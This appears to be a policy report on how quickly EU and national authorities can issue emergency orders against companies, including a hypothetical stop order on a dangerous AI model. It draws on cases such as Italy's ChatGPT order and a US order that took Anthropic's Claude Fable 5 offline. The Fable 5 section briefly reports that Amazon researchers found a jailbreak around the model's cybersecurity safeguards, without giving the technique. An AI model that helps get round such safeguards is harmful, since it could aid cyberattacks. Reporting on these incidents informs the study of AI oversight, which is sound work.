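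The unanimity requirement is therefore a poor guide to how long a decision will take. It adds almost no time when no government objects, but a single objection can delay a measure indefinitely. Governments might easily agree to act against an AI project that belonged to a hostile foreign government. Agreement would be harder for a popular American model, since thousands of European companies might depend on it and some governments would worry about retaliation. At least one government would be inclined to defend a leading European developer, though sanctions would be unlikely in that case anyway because they are a foreign policy tool.

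### Is Article 122 only for economic emergencies?

By Kreilinger's count, the Council adopted only five regulations under Article 122 between 2010 and 2022, then six in 2022 and 2023 and two in 2025. Critics think the Council has begun to treat an exceptional power as a normal way of making law. Some of the temporary measures have also lasted longer than planned. According to EU Reporter, the Commission proposed in late 2023 to extend three of the energy regulations by 12 months.

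In Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), legal scholars make the most serious objection. They argue that the measure on Russian assets is really foreign policy and that the treaties do not allow the Council to adopt it under Article 122. If they are right, the Council avoided a veto by describing a security measure as an economic one. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta reportedly had a milder concern. They added a statement to the minutes that the case should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity.

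The Council set out its economic reasoning in the preamble to *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025). It argued that Russia would spend the money on its war and on sabotage in the EU, leading to further disruption, higher defence spending and more refugees. It also cited an estimate that the typical member state's growth in 2022–2023 was 1.9 percentage points a year below the Commission's pre-invasion forecast. These costs are real, but nearly any serious security threat would also damage the economy. If economic damage is enough to justify using Article 122, the article has few limits in a crisis.

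The wording of Article 122 supports a broad reading, since it mentions shortages only as an example and its first paragraph does not contain the word "emergency". Mańko cites the head of the Commission's legal service, who wrote in a private capacity that a measure can count as economic if it has significant economic consequences. The Court of Justice also held in 1972 that an earlier version of the article gave the Council wide discretion. The Council's own lawyers are more cautious and think that measures under Article 122(1) must be economic and temporary and must respond to something urgent.

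A stop order might pass even this stricter test if an AI system were already disabling banks or power stations. A training run that had not yet harmed anyone would be harder to justify stopping. The preamble on Russian assets would help, since the Council relied partly on damage that Russia might do in future. But Russia had already been damaging the European economy for years, and the Council had figures for that damage. For a dangerous model still in training, officials would have only forecasts, and experts might disagree about them. Writing a convincing economic justification could take days unless lawyers had prepared one in advance.

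### The Parliament's case against SAFE

The Court of Justice could now clarify how far Article 122 goes, because the Parliament is asking it to annul the SAFE regulation in case C-560/25. According to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), a note by the Council's legal service, the Parliament argues that SAFE is industrial policy and should have been based on Article 173, which gives the Parliament a vote. It also argues that the Council did not adequately explain why it chose Article 122.

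The Parliament decided on 20 August 2025 to sue, but it supports the loans themselves and asked the Court to keep the regulation's effects in place. Chieze, in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Court to uphold the regulation, even though its aims resemble those of ordinary industrial policy. That seems plausible given the Court's past deference, but the Court has rarely had to rule on the present wording.

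The case was still pending in May 2026 (Bonini, 2026, *Kubilius*). Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, had told a member of the Parliament that annulment would not automatically suspend the programme. For the programme to continue, the Court would have to preserve the regulation's effects until the EU adopts a replacement through the ordinary procedure. Lending has gone ahead in the meantime, and the Council approved loans for France and the Czech Republic in April 2026.

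### Legal doubt usually comes too late to delay a measure

The Parliament's objections do not seem to have slowed SAFE. Its legal affairs committee decided unanimously that Article 122 was the wrong basis, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*, and Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, wrote to the Commission and the Council with the same objection. In early May 2025, senior national officials agreed to "take note" of the letter and "move on", as Thomas reported. The Council adopted the regulation about three weeks later. The four governments with doubts about the Russian assets measure also recorded them in a statement, which did not delay the measure.

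Challenging an EU measure in court does not suspend it. A judge has to order a suspension separately, and this is difficult to obtain. RT's French branch sued the Council on 8 March 2022 and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the ban on its broadcasts while the case was pending. The court's president refused on 30 March, and the ban stayed in force until the court upheld it on 27 July. Exxon also challenged the Council's 2022 energy rules, and that case was still open in December 2025, according to Kreilinger.

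An AI company would fight harder than the Parliament did over SAFE, because it would want the order lifted. It could argue that every week of delay gave its competitors a lead that financial compensation could not make up for. It might therefore obtain a suspension, which RT failed to do. But its application could take weeks, and by then a temporary halt might have served its purpose.

Legal doubt is more likely to cause delay before the Commission makes a proposal, when outsiders can't see it. Officials may spend days looking for a safer legal basis or decide not to act at all. SAFE is weak evidence of this, because the Commission had already chosen its legal basis when the public dispute began. In an AI case, the Commission's lawyers would have no precedent to follow, and a mistake could leave the EU owing compensation to one of the richest companies in the world. Settling the legal basis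 beforehand could save more time than any change to the Council's voting rules.

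## National decrees and regulators' orders

A national government seldom needs to spend days looking for a legal basis, as the Commission might before proposing a stop order. If no existing law fits the emergency, Italy's cabinet, for example, can write a new one in an evening. A minister or regulator who already has a suitable power can act even faster.

The clearest case so far of a government taking a leading AI model offline comes from the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide less than five hours later. European authorities have acted within days against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and TikTok, and the Dutch government took control of key decisions at a chipmaker. The authorities gave little explanation for most of these orders, and eased or ended most of them within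 two months.

### Decree-laws, ministers' orders and regulators' orders

Italy's constitution reserves decree-laws for extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. After the cabinet approves a decree, the president of the republic signs it, and it can take effect the day it is published in the official gazette. The government must present it to parliament that same day. Parliament has 60 days from publication to convert it into an ordinary law, with or without changes. Otherwise the decree loses its effect retroactively. Since 1996 the Constitutional Court has barred governments from simply reissuing an expired decree.

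Italy's cabinet adopted the country's first Covid-19 decree-law on a Saturday evening in February 2020, about two days after doctors in Lombardy found the first locally acquired case, and it was in force on Sunday. But publication in the official gazette can be delayed. After a motorway bridge in Genoa collapsed on 14 August 2018, the cabinet approved a decree-law on 13 September while ministries were still settling the details, and the gazette did not publish it until 28 September. The president can also refuse to sign a decree-law, as Giorgio Napolitano did in 2009 when the government tried to use one to keep doctors from withdrawing a patient's feeding tube.

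EU Directive 2015/1535 can delay national rules on online services because it requires governments to notify the Commission of drafts and normally to wait three months before adopting them. Governments can skip the wait if serious and unforeseeable circumstances threaten, for example, public safety. They must still notify the Commission, and if they don't, a company can ask a court to disregard the rule. An order addressed to a single company normally falls outside the directive, which is one reason to prefer such an order to a general ban.

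A minister's order under an existing statute needs neither a cabinet meeting nor a later vote in parliament. The minister can do only what the statute allows, but old emergency statutes are often broad. Regulators can act only within their own remit, and they are usually independent, so a prime minister cannot order them to act. They may also prefer milder tools, such as warnings, which do not take anything offline. After receiving complaints about deepfakes, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued a warning to users of platforms such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante, 2026).

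The table puts four European orders and the American one on the four clocks.

| Order | Event to awareness | Awareness to decision | Decision to legal force | Legal force to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, March 2023 | Unknown | At most 10 days | Up to a day | Up to a day |
| Italy, DeepSeek, January 2025 | About a week | 2 days | Less than a day | Negative for app stores, unclear for the website |
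| France, TikTok in New Caledonia, May 2024 | Hours | About 2 days | Less than a day | Less than a day, with gaps |
| Netherlands, Nexperia, September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Less than a day | Immediate, as the order mainly forbade changes |
| United States, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | At most 2 days | About a day | On receipt | Under 5 hours |

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, later confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of credit card details. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, read about the bug in the press. On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre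 2024* (2024). He cited missing privacy information, false statements about people, and the lack of both an age check and a legal basis for training on personal data.

The order took effect when OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The company did not stop training its models, and ChatGPT stayed available everywhere else.

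Stanzione could act this quickly because the Garante's internal rules let its president decide alone when there is no time to convene the board. The other three members ratified the order on 8 April, nine days later. The regulator sent OpenAI its first detailed questions on 4 April, after ChatGPT had gone offline. In a mailing-list post quoted in Benedetto's (2023) reply, the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the order never explained why the matter was too urgent for the board to meet. He had a point, since the bug was ten days old and the other problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch the previous November.

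OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later the board agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists them, including a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of one's data for training, and an age check. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* describes how the Garante let ChatGPT return after OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied.

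Two further conditions had later deadlines and went less smoothly. OpenAI was supposed to agree the content of a public information campaign with the regulator by 15 May, but it went ahead with the campaign without that agreement, and the two sides were still arguing in late June. The regulator had much less leverage once ChatGPT was back online.

DeepSeek was harder to stop than OpenAI. The Chinese company released a powerful model on 20 January 2025, and within days its chatbot was among the most downloaded apps in the world. The Garante sent it questions on 28 January and gave it 20 days to answer. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, well before the deadline, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had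 installed it could reportedly still use it. DeepSeek had less to lose by ignoring the regulator than OpenAI, which wanted to keep its Italian customers and a good reputation in Europe. The Garante also had no way to reach DeepSeek's servers in China.

### Why an EU headquarters slows other countries' regulators

In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national data protection authority could act against it directly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This changed in February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data. A company with its main establishment in one EU country answers chiefly to that country's regulator, its lead authority, for its cross-border activities. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others.

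The arrangement spares companies from dealing with 27 regulators, but it is slow. The lead authority investigates and circulates a draft decision. The other authorities have four weeks to object. If they and the lead authority can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the regulators sit, settles the dispute. That can take about two more months.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, but on appeal the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that Judge Damiana Colla based the ruling almost entirely on one procedural issue. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains that Ireland's regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority. The judge never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's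 AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the fine as the only one of its kind. The ruling did not concern the emergency order of 2023, but the Garante would need a different route to repeat that order today.

In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 of the GDPR lets a regulator that is not the lead authority immediately adopt provisional measures to protect people's rights. These measures last at most three months and apply only on the regulator's own territory. The regulator must send its reasons without delay to the other authorities concerned, the European Data Protection Board and the Commission. For permanent or EU-wide measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent decision, which the Board should adopt within two weeks by simple majority.

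Regulators can impose provisional measures very quickly. In January 2021 a ten-year-old girl died in Palermo, and press reports linked her death to a TikTok challenge. Although TikTok already had its European base in Ireland, the Garante used Article 66 to order it, within about two days, to stop processing the data of Italian users whose age it had not verified. TikTok began asking its Italian users to confirm their ages on 9 February, 18 days after the order.

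Extending a measure to the rest of Europe takes far longer. On 14 July 2023 Norway, which applies the GDPR but is not in the EU, banned Meta from using personal data for certain targeted advertising. On 26 September it asked the Board to make the ban permanent and Europe-wide. The Board agreed on 27 October, a month after the request rather than two weeks, and 105 days after Norway's order.

A lead authority can also move quickly. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the country's High Court to stop X from training its Grok model on Europeans' public posts. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, but it had been using the posts since May, so most of the delay came before the regulator went to court. An authority from another country that had noticed the problem in May could have used Article 66 to protect its own residents' data, but X could have kept using everyone else's.

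### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

On 13 May 2024, riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to change who could vote there. France responded with a government order rather than a regulator's. Two days after the riots began, Prime Minister Gabriel Attal announced that the government was blocking TikTok in the territory because rioters were using it to organise and to spread calls for violence.

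Compliance took almost no time, because the territory's public telecoms company runs the only mobile network. Some residents used virtual private networks to get around the block. A government on the European mainland would have to deal with several networks and, in a case like TikTok's, with EU rules on online services that mostly do not apply in New Caledonia.

The legal basis was much weaker. France had also declared a state of emergency, but the law governing it lets the interior minister interrupt an online service only if the service incites or glorifies terrorism. The government therefore relied in court on a doctrine of exceptional circumstances that judges had developed during the First World War. Two civil liberties groups and several residents asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the block. A judge refused on 23 May because they had not shown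 that the matter was urgent enough. The government ended the block on 29 May.

In its full ruling on 1 April 2025, ten months later, the Conseil d'État annulled Attal's decision. It accepted that a prime minister can shut down a social network without any specific statute if events are grave enough, but only for as long as it takes to find and set up a less restrictive alternative, such as removing particular functions. Attal's block was unlawful because it covered the whole service for an indefinite period and was not tied to the lack of an alternative.

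This ruling helps more than it hinders a government facing a dangerous AI service. French ministers now know they can order a complete shutdown first and look for a milder measure while the shutdown is in force, as long as the order provides for that search.

### The Dutch order over Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. He used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency supply law that no minister had invoked before. For up to a year, Nexperia needed his consent to move equipment, technology or parts of its business. Karremans feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was shifting know-how and production out of Europe. The next day, a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia managers.

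The public did not learn of the order until 12 October, but China's government had already responded on 4 October by banning exports of Nexperia products from China, where the company finishes most of its chips. Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple, but cars contain hundreds of them, and within weeks carmakers warned that they might have to halt production. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, following talks with China. The court's measures stayed in place.

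Karremans acted quickly on a risk he considered serious, using a law that wasn't written for chip technology. The order took effect at once, but he apparently had no response ready for the export ban. A country that shut down a foreign-owned AI project could face similar pressure, for instance over the chips in its own data centres, and might have to decide within weeks whether to back down.

### How the United States took Claude Fable 5 offline

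On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model that is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had additional safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

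Within two days researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), which they reported to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, in a conversation about something else. The officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who spoke to him the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

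According to a source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes. The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. The Anthropic source said the government had given no details of the threat. The administration also had more time to prepare than the Friday timetable suggests. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. So the day between Jassy's call and the letter may be the time it took to carry out a plan that some officials already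 favoured.

Lutnick's order barred access only for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. European customers lost access that night, although no European authority had decided anything.

#### Legal basis and stated reason

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but this one was broader than any before it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to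 the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions he relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department had apparently never used it before. The second is a regulation on goods that foreign military intelligence services might obtain.

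Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including citizens of American allies. It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's reading "a considerable stretch". The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

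Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, and the two sides disputed whether they did.

#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic obeyed the order and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if every such finding led to a recall.

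Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but later evidence mostly supports it. Anthropic's tests over the following two weeks showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do so too, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the report's researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

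The administration disagreed. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another official said that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the government acted against only one developer. On the public evidence, this jailbreak was a poor reason to shut down the model, although officials may have had information they could not publish.

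Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier. The company wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts, and many outsiders also objected to the lack of one. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from members of Congress of both parties, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the consultation steps in the 2018 Act, what evidence he had, and what would persuade him to lift the order. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected to the total lack of rules on how a government may turn off such a model.

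#### Eighteen days

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick let an approved group of organisations use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

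In return, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for new models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane is not a neutral observer, because the law firm represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had sued over the order. Legion dropped its case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

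### Fast orders and late corrections

In each of these cases, any correction came from the authority itself, long before a court could act. The Garante set terms for ChatGPT's return after 12 days. France unblocked TikTok after two weeks, Lutnick lifted his order after 18 days and Karremans suspended his after 50. Courts eventually ruled against the French and Italian authorities, but only after the services had been back for many months. The authorities moved sooner mostly because of bargaining with the company or, in Nexperia's case, pressure from China. A large AI developer can send its engineers to the capital within two days, but a small one might wait much longer for someone to notice that an order against it was a mistake.

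These cases are well known partly because people argued about them, so they probably overstate how often fast orders go wrong. They also leave out emergencies in which an authority hesitated and issued no order.

Some of the thin reasoning was unavoidable, because an authority with one day to decide cannot test a model properly. Both the Garante and the Commerce Department did most of their fact-finding after the service was offline, which may be the right order for a truly dangerous model. Anthropic lost revenue and annoyed its customers but could restart Fable 5 after 18 days, whereas nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid.

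But haste does not explain every omission. An expiry date takes one sentence to write. Unconverted decree-laws in Italy and provisional measures under Article 66 expire automatically, so no one has to set a date during the emergency. Attal could have set a time limit on his block the day he announced it, and Lutnick could have told Anthropic what it had to fix. Members of Congress were still asking him for that information six days after his letter.

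## Emergencies in which national governments and Brussels both acted

Comparing how quickly national governments and the EU acted in the same emergency is fairer than listing quick national orders, because someone else could pick cases that favour Brussels. A national authority acted first in all four cases below, by between a few hours and more than five months.

| Emergency | First national act in the EU | EU act | Gap |
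|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of protective equipment | France, 3 March 2020 | Commission, 14 March 2020 | 11 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes | United Kingdom, 12 March 2019 | EU aviation agency, 12 March 2019 | Hours |
| Russian aircraft in European airspace | Poland, 25 February 2022 | Council, 28 February 2022 | 3 days |
| Meta's ban on rival AI assistants | Italy, 22 December 2025 | Commission, 9 June 2026 | 169 days |

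### Protective equipment, March 2020

At the end of February 2020 Italy asked other EU countries for masks and other protective equipment. On 10 March Maurizio Massari, Italy's ambassador to the EU, wrote that none had responded. By then the two largest member states had restricted supplies. On 3 March France requisitioned protective masks by decree, including the output of French manufacturers. The next day Germany banned most exports of masks, gloves and protective suits, even to other EU countries.

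The Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2020/402 on 14 March, and it entered into force on Sunday 15 March. Exporters now needed a national authority's permission to send protective equipment out of the EU, while trade between member states stayed free. The Commission used the same urgency power that it later used for vaccines, so formal procedure does not explain the 11 days. France and Germany only had to keep equipment at home, but the Commission had the harder task of getting them to release some of it to countries like Italy. EU-wide export controls made that easier, because a German mask sold to Italy could no longer be resold freely outside the EU. Germany repealed its ban on 19 March, and France loosened its requisition for imported masks around the same time.

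Meanwhile, the national measures had hurt other countries. On 5 March French authorities seized about four million masks at a warehouse in Lyon belonging to Mölnlycke, a Swedish medical supplier. Many of them were meant for Italy and Spain, and Sweden was still pressing for their release weeks later. German customs officers stopped a lorry carrying 240,000 masks to Switzerland. The Commission's own regulation at first created a similar problem by requiring permits for exports to Switzerland and Norway, whose hospitals rely on the same suppliers. The Commission exempted both countries on 19 March.

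France was therefore 11 days faster, but its speed made the shortage worse for a hospital in Lombardy. A government that commandeered its data centres during an AI emergency could likewise cut off services that neighbouring countries depend on.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the aviation exception

On Sunday 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier. China grounded the model on Monday. Early on Tuesday afternoon the United Kingdom, then still an EU member, closed its airspace to the plane, and Ireland, France, Germany and others did the same within hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, based in Cologne, then suspended all 737 MAX flights in Europe from 7 p.m. UTC that day. The United States followed on Wednesday.

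EASA could keep up with national governments because it is a standing agency with the power to ground aircraft. EU law already made it responsible for the airworthiness of aircraft designs. When its experts find an unsafe condition, it can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, which binds the aircraft's operators without a vote by ministers or a decision by the Commission. A second directive that evening covered airlines from outside the EU.

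Compliance is also unusually easy in aviation. Airlines routinely receive airworthiness directives and could lose their right to fly if they ignored one. Regulators know which airlines operate which aircraft, and air traffic controllers can refuse the planes entry. Two Turkish Airlines flights to Britain turned back in mid-air after the British ban.

Under EU aviation law, a member state may react immediately to a serious safety problem, without waiting for EASA, as long as it notifies the Commission, EASA and the other states. A national regulator can therefore protect its own airspace while EASA decides whether to act for all member states. The national bans on that Tuesday may have pushed EASA to act sooner, since it would have looked negligent if much of Europe had grounded an aircraft it still considered safe.

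Nobody yet knew why the second aircraft had crashed. The British regulator said it was acting as a precaution because it lacked enough information from the flight recorder. Investigators later found that faulty flight-control software was a central cause of both crashes, so the precaution was justified. EASA did not let the model fly again until 27 January 2021, more than 22 months after grounding it.

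The response looks much slower when measured from the first crash, which was 134 days before the European bans. EASA and the national regulators all had the power to ground the aircraft during that time, but they relied on revised instructions for pilots instead. The second crash made the danger obvious, whereas judging the software after the first would have required a detailed understanding of the design. A standing agency shortens the time between recognizing a danger and deciding what to do, but it helps with recognizing the danger before another disaster only if its staff understand the product well enough.

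### Russian aircraft, February 2022

On Friday 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland and the Czech Republic announced that they would close their airspace to Russian airlines from midnight. The Baltic states and Romania joined them on Saturday, and most of western Europe followed on Sunday. Ursula von der Leyen announced an EU-wide ban the same day, and the Council adopted it on Monday with immediate effect, under the sanctions procedure it also used against RT.

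By then the EU ban added few countries, but it made the rules uniform. It covered Russian-registered aircraft and any aircraft that a Russian person or company owned, chartered or controlled, so an oligarch could not avoid the ban by using a private jet registered elsewhere. It set common exceptions for emergency landings and humanitarian flights. It also stopped any one government from reopening its airspace under Russian pressure.

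That pressure began at once, when Russia closed its airspace to Polish, Czech and Bulgarian airlines on Saturday. On Monday it extended the closure to 36 countries, including the whole EU, so the first governments to act faced retaliation alone for only about two days. The wider closure affected some countries much more than others. Finland's national airline, Finnair, had built much of its business on the short route to Asia over Siberia, and its flights to Tokyo lengthened from about nine hours to about thirteen.

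Brussels kept pace with national governments on some measures that weekend. On Friday, the same day as the Polish announcement, the Council banned the sale of aircraft and spare parts to Russia and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their existing contracts. National governments generally left this to the EU, which has exclusive power over trade with non-EU countries. By contrast, any transport ministry can close its country's airspace in an evening.

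### Meta and rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

The largest gap is in the only case about AI. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's service for businesses, which would leave its own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on the app. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*, the ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to companies already using the service. The assistants affected included ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller ones like Luzia.

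Both the Commission and national competition authorities can enforce the EU's ban on abusing a dominant market position. Their investigations often take years, and by the end the competitors they were meant to protect may have left the market. The authorities can therefore impose interim measures. To do so under Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on antitrust procedure, the Commission must show that the company seems "at first sight" to have broken the rules and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

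#### Italy's 27 days and the Commission's 187

Since July, the Italian authority had been investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. On 25 November it added the new terms to the case and opened a procedure for interim measures, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025). It read Meta's written arguments, heard the parties and ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms* dates the order to 22 December, two days before the public announcement. The procedure took 27 days and finished more than three weeks before existing providers were due to lose access.

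The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December, covering the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) except Italy. The dates in the table come from the Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026), Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* and PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

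| Date | Step | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens its case | 0 |
| 9 February 2026 | It sends Meta formal charges and announces its intention to impose interim measures | 67 |
| 2 March | Meta replies | 88 |
| 4 March | Meta replaces the ban with a fee | 90 |
| 15 April | The Commission sends new charges about the fee and extends its case to Italy | 132 |
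| 5 May | Oral hearing | 152 |
| 9 June | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access | 187 |

*Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls the two months between the opening of the case and the charges "remarkably fast by EU antitrust standards". But the ban on existing providers had already been in force for 25 days when the Commission sent the charges.

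#### Why the Commission took longer

Norton Rose Fulbright attributes the difference to procedure and legal tests. The Commission goes through nearly the same steps for an interim measure as for a final decision. It has to open its file to the company, exchange written arguments and offer an oral hearing. According to Gürer, Duval and Dibbits, lawyers at Linklaters, 12 national authorities use a less demanding legal test than the Commission. In Austria, for instance, the authority needs only initial evidence of an infringement and does not have to show harm.

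Procedure is a more convincing explanation for the gap with Italy than an easier test, which cannot explain much of it because the Italian authority also relied on a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The Italian authority had a head start because it was already investigating Meta AI on WhatsApp.

Meta also prolonged the case by replacing its ban with a fee. The existing charges no longer matched Meta's conduct, so the Commission had to write new ones and hear Meta again, and the order came 97 days after the fee. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for rivals to pay sustainably. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reported Meta's position that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large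 companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Whatever Meta's motive, a company that changes its behaviour partway through a case can delay an order by months. An AI developer facing a stop order could try something similar, for example by adding a new safeguard just before the decision.

The Commission also has reason to be careful with interim measures. In 2001 it imposed them on IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the EU court suspended them within a few months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal assessment, and the Commission eventually withdrew them. The Commission did not use the power again until 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. It opened proceedings and sent charges on the same day, but still needed 112 days to reach an order.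 The Meta order is only the second interim measures order under Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since 2004.

Fast national action carries legal risks. Brazil's competition authority imposed interim measures on Meta on 12 January 2026, and a federal court suspended them shortly afterwards.

#### What the two orders achieved

Italy's order was early, but it may not have helped Meta's competitors much. Meta responded by charging them for access to WhatsApp in Italy, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. When Meta introduced a fee in the rest of Europe in March, the Commission concluded that it had practically the same effect as the ban. The Commission's slower order closed this loophole by giving Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to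 WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta did not comply, it could face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover and daily penalties.

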